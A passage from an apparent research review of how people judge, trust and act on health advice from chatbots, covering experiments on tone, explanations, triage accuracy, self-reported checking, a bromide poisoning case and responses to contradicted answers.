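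The extra errors could matter a good deal if people are also more willing to believe a warm chatbot. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its user accepts 35% of the wrong answers, the rate for the reference participant in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. She then believes a false answer to 7% of her questions. If a warm version is wrong 27.4% of the time and she accepts 53% of its errors, she believes a false answer to about 14.5% of them. This doubling is only an illustration, because the two increases come from different experiments with different questions and the increase in acceptance is tentative. Still, it suggests that experiments with fixed content may underestimate the effect of releasing a warmer model.

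Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an in-person study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, in which 64 participants discussed investments with chatbot advisers of different personalities. Participants preferred the extroverted adviser and reported more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. Its pleasant manner seems to have influenced them more than the quality of its advice, which most people would find hard to judge in one session.

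### Why the results on tone conflict

"Friendly" meant something different in each of these experiments. Liao and Sundar combined small talk, memory and a typing effect, while Yazan and colleagues added compliments and emojis to an already conversational chatbot. The comparison versions differed at least as much. The plain Aida had little appeal beyond its information, but the scientific chatbot of Degachi and colleagues had the manner of a health expert, which is also persuasive. A friendly tone could therefore increase trust more than a neutral tone but no more than an authoritative one.

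The experiments also measured different outcomes. A slight shift in feeling is enough to raise a credibility rating, but a change in tone that moves the average rating by a fraction of a point will change true-or-false answers only among people who were close to undecided. Experiments that count answers therefore need more participants to detect the same effect, and the one by Degachi and colleagues had far fewer than the one by Liao and Sundar.

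Finally, the studies differed in how directly participants interacted with the chatbot. Tone has had no detectable effect in written medical vignettes, where people read an exchange and judge the advice in it. These readers see the chatbot greet and reassure someone else, so they have little reason to feel that it is keeping them company or answering them personally. Participants in the ginger experiment did send a prompt, but the reply was scripted. Yazan and colleagues let people write to a working chatbot, which is closer to ordinary use. However, this gives researchers less control over what each person reads, and makes a small effect of tone harder to distinguish from the effects of everything else that varies between conversations.

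## Can people recognise false health advice from a chatbot?

People notice some of the false health advice that chatbots give them, mainly when it contradicts something they already know. They miss plausible errors much more often. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people do overall, partly because researchers have tested them on very different errors. For example, people can more easily reject the claim that heartburn is never dangerous than the suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision is probably eye strain.

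### Telling good answers from poor ones

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site where doctors reply. They had GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They took 30 answers from each class, added 30 of the doctors' answers, and ran three experiments, each with about 100 people who read ten answers apiece.

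In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy AI answers, and 53% for the high-accuracy AI answers, which is no better than chance. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) had found that 392 people did slightly better, identifying the author correctly about 65% of the time. Those people knew that half of the ten answers came from ChatGPT and earned a bonus for correct guesses, so they had more reason to look for clues.

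Nov and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's answers were accurate, so their results on recognising its writing don't show whether people can recognise a medical error. They also asked how much people would trust a chatbot with different tasks. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 for matters like appointments and insurance, but only 2.90 for diagnosis and 2.89 for treatment. This lower trust offers little protection to people who don't realise that a chatbot wrote the advice.

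In their second experiment, Shekar and colleagues did not reveal who had written the answers and asked participants to judge their quality.

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the differences in their willingness to follow the advice could have been due to chance. If we count the high-accuracy AI answers as true and the low-accuracy ones as false, participants could barely tell the two apart (d′ ≈ 0.5) and were strongly inclined to accept both (c ≈ −1.4).

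"Low accuracy" did not always mean false, because an answer fell into that class if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers and judged the AI's to be less accurate, but six other physicians who did not know the source found no reliable difference. Participants may therefore have been right to accept some of the low-accuracy answers. But a general prejudice against AI would have lowered the ratings of all the AI answers, so the high-accuracy ones were probably still better on average.

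The doctors' answers also set a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such forums are usually volunteers and may not give their best answers. Some had obviously typed in a hurry, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer is easier to read, and a lay reader would need some medical knowledge to recognise that the doctor's is better.

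These ratings reflect how convincing the text was more than trust in chatbots, because the researchers asked participants to imagine asking their own doctor the questions. In the third experiment, they told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The "doctor" label made the high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy but made no detectable difference to the low-accuracy ones, so telling people that an AI had written the advice did not make them more wary of the poorer answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but their remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice.

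### Five pieces of bad advice

People did considerably better in a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, three for each of five health complaints. For each complaint, two of the chatbot's answers were accurate and one was not. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale. Even so, 11% to 36% of them, depending on the answer, judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate.

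| Inaccurate advice about | Judged it accurate | Neutral | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |

On average, participants accepted 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, nearly three times the figure for the GPT-3 answers, and a c close to zero, which means they had almost no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers. Both calculations are rough because they pool different people and questions, but the gap in d′ is large.

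The most likely reason for the gap is that some of these errors were much more obvious than others. The chatbot told the user with heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous, and few people believe that a recurring symptom is never dangerous. It told the user with the headache that the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water. That is reasonable advice for many headaches, so a reader would have to know that disturbed vision can be a sign of something more serious to reject it.

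Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study were best at rejecting bad advice about heartburn and second-worst at rejecting it about chest pain. These results don't fit the researchers' suggestion that people catch false reassurance more easily when they know a complaint is dangerous, as with chest pain or a child's fever, and less easily with rashes and heartburn.

Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, which may also have affected the results. If that order followed the numbering in the paper, the heartburn and fever questions came last, when participants had already read several bad answers and may have learned to look for them. They would also have read accurate advice about chest pain, including a warning that it could be a heart attack and an instruction to call the emergency services, just before the inaccurate version. Even so, only 42% rejected it. People who ask a chatbot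 about chest pain at home don't usually have a correct answer to compare with the wrong one.

The researchers labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate without having a clinician check them. Some participants counted as missing an error may therefore have had a defensible view, especially about the headache. The survey also did not include advice from a doctor for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have caught the same mistakes if a person had made them.

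### Tone, disclaimers and health literacy

Denecke and Gabarron also varied whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative, but participants hardly noticed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tentative answers 4.98 for confidence on average and the confident ones 4.87. Accuracy affected these ratings far more. The five inaccurate answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.3, and every accurate answer averaged at least 4.8. Even the flat statement that heartburn is never dangerous scored only 4.0. Participants seem to have marked down everything about an answer they did not believe, including how confident it sounded.

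Some participants wrote in comments that words like "probably" and "maybe" made them trust the advice less. Yet the false answer that participants accepted most often, about a headache, began with "It's probably". The survey is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because the researchers did not vary tone separately from accuracy or check beforehand that readers would notice the difference.

Disclaimers were not consistently related to whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share who said they would ranged from 50% for accurate advice about a rash to 89% for the bad advice about heartburn. This range probably reflects what people thought of the advice. Six of the seven answers with disclaimers were accurate, while four of the eight without them were inaccurate. Since people have more reason to seek a second opinion about advice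 they disbelieve, this comparison could make disclaimers look useless even if they worked. The published percentages for the answers without disclaimers are also inconsistent with one another.

The disclaimers also differed in wording. Some said only that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion, while the one about chest pain came with an instruction to go to an emergency room. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings like the latter, which name the danger and tell the user what to do. That is sensible, but their survey did not compare specific and general warnings with other conditions kept the same. It provides only weak evidence that disclaimers fail, but it also gives no good reason to rely on a standard one.

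Participants who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot detectably more or less. Only six of the 115 described themselves as not confident, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A more basic problem is that the analysis looked at trust across all 15 answers, accurate and inaccurate together. A well-informed person who trusted the accurate answers more than others did and the inaccurate ones less could have the same average as everyone else, despite having much better judgement. The result therefore concerns how readily people trust the answers overall, and leaves open whether health literacy helps them tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

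Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) provide a better test of presentation in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 people true and false health information in one of three formats, either a language model's response, an online news article or a forum discussion. Participants could generally tell true from false, but they found the false information more credible in the chatbot and forum formats than in the article, a medium-sized effect. Since the forum format also raised credibility, a belief that machines are objective is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

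### Explanations that persuade

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its advice, and readers might use them to check it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 people who had no medical training. Each participant decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without an AI's diagnosis. The AI was always right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

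A program trained to classify skin images made the diagnosis. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the program's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the explanation to justify the diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

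| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy, although the paper and the news reports write them with a percent sign. We can confirm this from the mix of photographs, since ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 points average to a gain of about 7.7 points, which matches the overall figure. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, which the paper reports as an increase of 6.1%.

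The explanation accounts for only part of the 21-point loss. Participants lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong diagnosis with no explanation. Adding a written explanation increased the loss by about 6.5 points, or 4.8 points after Xu and colleagues adjusted for other differences (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The explanation therefore probably made wrong diagnoses more persuasive, but the size of the extra harm is uncertain.

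These figures imply that an AI that gives written explanations improves laypeople's accuracy if it is right more than about 61% of the time. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, and that missing a melanoma is no worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the benefit came from avoiding false alarms. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas, because the photographs were evenly split between the two.

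The explanations were hard to dismiss because they were often partly true. In one case the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a reader who checked the photograph could easily think she saw it, which would have made her more certain of the wrong answer.

Poor explanations also influenced participants. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, low-quality written ones still helped participants more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This suggests that participants responded largely to being given a fluent reason and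 much less to its content.

### Does medical knowledge protect people?

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin diseases in photographs. The AI's help raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes this to experts comparing the AI's reasons with what they already know, while less experienced users can treat them as part of the evidence.

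That explanation is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. Their task was much harder than choosing between melanoma and mole, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A physician could also have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate, by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

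A comparison of the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task is more useful. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI had also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, and people with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. However, this measure partly reflects ability, because someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the photographs it got wrong would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

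Incorrect AI advice can mislead physicians too. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised multicentre study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Physicians' tendency to defer also seems to depend on when they see the advice. Among those who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, although the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

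Knowledge explains the laypeople's results better than general caution does. The survey participants rejected bad advice about heartburn because most people know enough about heartburn to see that the advice was absurd, but few know what disturbed vision might mean or how an irregular mole differs from a melanoma. The people setting up a computer with a faulty security chatbot also resisted bad advice mostly on subjects they understood. A parent who has nursed several children through fevers may therefore judge a chatbot's advice about fever well but not its advice about a mole.

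## Do people act on a chatbot's health advice without checking it?

Some people act on a chatbot's health advice without checking it, but many also ignore a chatbot when it is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to decide what to do about medical problems such as a sudden severe headache. Participants who consulted a chatbot chose no better than those who used a search engine or their own knowledge, although the chatbots usually identified the problem when researchers gave them the full details.

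### Chatbots with and without their users

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the best course of action for each, from five options ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they based it on.

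Bean and colleagues preregistered the trial and ran it between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or to a control group. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

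When researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one a little under half the time. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of action, and all tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

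The chatbots' own recommendations were right only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who gave the chatbot every detail and did exactly what it recommended would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. The chatbots were much better at naming conditions, so that is where users' accuracy fell furthest below the chatbots' own.

### Where the right answers got lost

The transcripts show how often each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

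| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the second column is about 26 percentage points lower than the first, a drop that occurred before the participant had a correct suggestion to accept or reject. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pains were or how often they occurred. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer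 was gallstones.

The Star also attributes about half of the mistakes to users. This seems to misread the figure of 16 conversations out of 30, which were sampled from all conversations, not only from those that went wrong. The chatbots also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, the participant who got the right advice had described "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was, but a layperson may not realise that this matters.

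A second problem was that participants often left out the chatbot's correct suggestions. The chatbot mentioned relevant conditions in roughly 69% of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final responses. They therefore left out the relevant condition in at least about half of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned one.

This counts as underreliance, but distrust may not be the reason. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Participants apparently had trouble telling which suggestion was right, much as people in other experiments have had trouble rating false medical answers. Some may also have overlooked or forgotten a suggestion.

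The scoring made this underreliance look especially harmful. Participants got credit for naming any relevant condition and lost nothing for wrong ones, so someone who copied down every chatbot suggestion would have scored about 69%. That strategy would work poorly outside the trial, where a woman whose chatbot suggests both a migraine and a haemorrhage has to decide whether to stay at home or go to hospital.

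Lack of trust mostly does not explain the incomplete messages, since someone who trusts a chatbot completely may still forget to say where it hurts. One participant, however, seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. Some participants may also have relied on the chatbot too much. Following the advice to stay in a dark room would have been dangerous for someone with a brain haemorrhage, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The trial's main results do not distinguish people misled by a chatbot from people who reached a wrong answer on their own.

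Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how much it helps.

Participants in the trial were not ill. A person with real stomach pain knows where it is and can answer questions about it, which should make her messages more complete, though she may also be too frightened to read the reply carefully. The models are also old, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since dealt with some of the problems. But its newer product still has trouble judging urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test a health service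 that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. When the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, usually towards less urgent care. What users tell a chatbot evidently still affects the advice they get, but this test had no human users, so it cannot show what they would have done with that advice.

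### What people say they do

Surveys cover real health problems but rely on people's own reports of what they did. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about the health information they had found online in the past year. Respondents were asked whether they had cross-checked the information from each kind of source and whether they had followed it.

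| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

People followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from any other source except voice assistants. They also cross-checked chatbots less often than search engines, health websites, social media or forums. Yun and Bickmore describe this pattern as more cautious. That may be true of following less advice, but checking less of it is cautious only if people skipped the check because they had already decided to ignore the answer. The topics people asked about may also matter. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about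 fitness, but only 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users.

The two percentages give only a range for how many people followed a chatbot's advice without checking it. Thirty people followed its advice and 12 cross-checked it, so the number who followed without checking is between 18 (29%), if all 12 were among the 30, and 30 (48%), if none were. This range assumes that each person either always checked or never did. Someone who looked up a warning about a drug but started a diet the chatbot suggested without checking it would count as a checker.

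The sample is also small. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 61% for following advice and from about 11% to 31% for checking it. The survey therefore can't show that people follow chatbots less than social media, though the difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger survey would narrow these intervals but would not correct faulty memories or close the gap between reported and logged checking that Yazan and colleagues found.

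People who checked a chatbot's answer mostly used Google or established medical websites. Nobody mentioned asking a doctor or nurse, although that was the most common way of checking search engine results. People with a more positive attitude to AI cross-checked slightly less (ρ = −0.13) and followed advice slightly more (ρ = 0.13). Yun and Bickmore reverse the first correlation in their discussion section. Both correlations cover every online source, not only chatbots, and each accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people.

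Larger surveys give more reliable numbers on related questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June. It found that 34% use chatbots for health and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among the health users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% find it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't show whether people follow the information, since someone may find an answer helpful because it told her not to worry.

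In a survey conducted in February and March by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 58% of the 407 people who had consulted AI about their physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among all respondents under 30, 36% had consulted AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so more than half of the young users did not follow up with a professional. Many of them may have had only a minor illness, such as a cold. A visit that was already scheduled also counts as following up, even if the patient never mentioned the chatbot.

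West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports the survey question that comes closest to measuring whether people act on the advice. Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025, and 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said that because of its advice they had not seen a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health estimates that this represents roughly 14 million Americans. That looks too high, because 14% of the 66 million people it counts as having used AI for health is about 9 million. We also don't know how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

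Only 33% of these recent users told Gallup they trusted the information, and 34% distrusted it. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for physical health trust it for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who don't. The figures for users differ so much partly because Gallup let respondents say they neither trusted nor distrusted the information, and a third did. KFF's comparison doesn't show whether people use AI because they trust it or come to trust it by using it. A later KFF poll, from May (KFF, 2026), found that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly feel confident they can tell true information from false in what it gives them. KFF asked about checking only in relation to social media.

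The wider literature also has few studies of what patients do after a chatbot advises them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which people said they were less willing to follow a chatbot than a physician. The reviewers note that this evidence, like the surveys on self-diagnosis, is largely about what people intend to do.

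### Patients who check other sources with a chatbot

Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or high blood pressure. 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information from social media and other online platforms. Only 45% agreed that they trusted the medical information the chatbot gave them, but 67% were comfortable relying on it alongside professional care.

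A chatbot's mistake could harm these patients more than a mistake in a first search, because it might confirm a rumour they were right to doubt. A correct answer could equally stop them from believing a false rumour. The survey doesn't show which happens more often, because Alzghaibi did not test whether the chatbots' answers were right. Alzghaibi also recruited through patient groups on WhatsApp and Facebook, whose members are probably more active online than most people with these conditions.

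*Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots* (Alzghaibi, Mughal and colleagues, 2026), a related survey of 322 Saudi patients with high blood pressure, found that WhatsApp was the main place where people verified health information (51.9%). The paper contradicts itself on whether people who search more trust chatbots less. The reported results link more searching to higher trust, but the conclusion says that active searching lowers it, so the survey doesn't establish whether trust rises or falls with searching.

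### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old American with no psychiatric history arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, because the usual test can register bromide as chloride. A bromide test found 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

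Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and decided to try eliminating chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and for three months used sodium bromide bought online instead of salt. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after leaving.

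Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him, because his doctors never had access to the conversation. They suspect that the answer concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. An accurate statement about cleaning products would become dangerous misinformation if the reader thought it was about food. This resembles the conversations in the British trial that failed because the chatbot lacked relevant information.

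The case shows that a person with some training in a relevant subject can still follow a chatbot's advice for months and be seriously harmed. It does not show how often this happens, since doctors publish case reports about unusual cases. It is also unclear how much the man's trust in ChatGPT contributed. The experiment was his own idea, he already kept to an extremely restrictive diet, and the report does not record whether he looked up the safety of eating bromide. Later models seem less likely to make this mistake. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, asked four chatbots the man's question in October, and none repeated the mistake.

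### What doctors see

Doctors are more likely to see social media than chatbots as the main source of medical misinformation. The Physicians Foundation surveyed more than 1,000 US physicians, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *New Survey Shows Health Misinformation on the Rise* (2026). TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that 48% of them named social media as the biggest driver and 3% named AI chatbots. But a third said that AI frequently contributes, and another 49% said it sometimes does.

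Doctors can base these impressions only on the patients they see and what those patients choose to tell them. The man with bromide poisoning at first reported taking no medicines or supplements, and mentioned ChatGPT only after treatment had cleared his mind. A doctor may never hear about a patient who stays at home because a chatbot reassured her. And if a patient sees a false cure in a social media video and a chatbot then tells her it works, she may tell her doctor only about the video.

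## What happens when a chatbot's answer is contradicted?

A chatbot's answer may clash with what the user already believes, a doctor or website may contradict it, or the chatbot may take it back. In surveys, people overwhelmingly say they would side with a doctor against an AI. The results of experiments are less clear, partly because few of them make people choose between conflicting answers. In one experiment, a chatbot corrected its own mistake. People gave up the false claim about as readily as when another source corrected it, and they trusted the chatbot more.

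### Answers that clash with the user's beliefs

People tend to trust a chatbot less when it disagrees with them. In one survey experiment, 66 American liberals and conservatives saw six answers about divisive subjects such as gun laws and abortion. The researchers had told versions of GPT-4o to respond as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, with three citations or none. Participants rated each chatbot's performance (whether it seemed reliable and competent) and its morality (whether it seemed ethical, open and well-meaning) on seven-point scales.

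| Answer | Trust in performance | Trust in morality |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the participant's views | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Was moderate | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Confirmed the participant's views | +0.55 | +0.97 |

The first row gives the estimated rating for an answer without citations, and the other rows give the difference from that rating. Disagreement lowered trust in the chatbot's competence as well as its morality, although the questions were mostly about values. Moderate answers earned about as much trust as answers that agreed with the user, so a chatbot may not need to repeat a user's politics to keep her trust.

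Citations had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, even for answers that challenged participants' views, where the researchers had expected citations to help most. By contrast, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised trust even when they were random and unrelated to the answer. They had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and attached zero, one or five citations to its replies.

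The subject matter may explain the difference. A person who rejects an answer about abortion may also reject its sources, while a person asking an uncontroversial question has no such reason to reject them. Participants in the political experiment also saw only screenshots, so they could not open the links, and with 66 people the experiment could have missed a small effect. Ding and colleagues found lower trust among people who checked the citations. Some may have found that a citation was irrelevant, but people who already doubted the answer were probably also more likely to check.

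A chatbot that appeals to opposing values can even strengthen the view it argues against. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot used only factual information but framed it in terms of particular values. Some participants reported becoming more committed to their original position when those values opposed it.

People don't always avoid being contradicted. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) let participants choose which AI adviser to consult about a dilemma. 40% of the time, they chose an adviser that shared their values but recommended a different decision, compared with 31% for one that agreed with them on both and 29% for one that agreed only with their decision. People may be more willing to listen to a chatbot that contradicts them if it argues from values they hold, though they may still not accept its argument.

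The evidence also conflicts on questions with a correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people are unlikely to change their minds when an AI's advice opposes their own judgement, even if the AI is right. The AI was right 77% of the time across the paper's datasets, so this reluctance made people less accurate. Results improved when the person and the AI judged independently and a second person, who hadn't seen either judgement, settled their disagreements. But Jones and colleagues found that students gave up correct answers much more often after a conversation with an AI than after a one-line hint, so people may resist a bare recommendation more easily than an argument.

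### When a doctor or a search engine disagrees

Most patients and medical students side with the doctor when asked about a hypothetical disagreement between a doctor and an AI. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* reports that 66.8% of 229 patients wanted the doctor's diagnosis to prevail if the two differed, while 2.6% chose the AI's and about a quarter were undecided. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of students said that a doctor's judgement should prevail even over a well-tested and accurate algorithm.

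Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither covered chatbots. Their questions were also about whose decision *should* count, which is partly a matter of responsibility. A patient may want the doctor to have the final say about her treatment and still worry that the AI was right.

Experiments that vary the source of advice find a smaller preference for human advisers. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 1,502 US adults read a conversation in which a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT gave someone health advice. Participants trusted the human nurse more, but their ratings also depended on whether the advice was intuitive. For credibility, the published statistics imply that source and intuitiveness each accounted for about 3% of the variation left after other factors, although PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes intuitiveness as mattering most. Source accounted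 for only about 1% when participants judged whether the person in the story should take the advice. Counterintuitive advice from a human nurse might therefore have little advantage over intuitive advice from a chatbot, although no participant saw a human nurse and a chatbot disagree.

In simpler tasks, the preference for human advice can disappear. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which laypeople gave an answer, saw the same advice labelled as either human or AI, and answered again. They revised their answers by similar amounts whichever label they saw. Jones and colleagues found that human persuaders who were consistently helpful succeeded less often than a language model that was sometimes misleading. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the model may also have argued better.

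An AI's disagreement can weaken a patient's trust in her doctor even if she doesn't think the AI is right. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 US adults had a short stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

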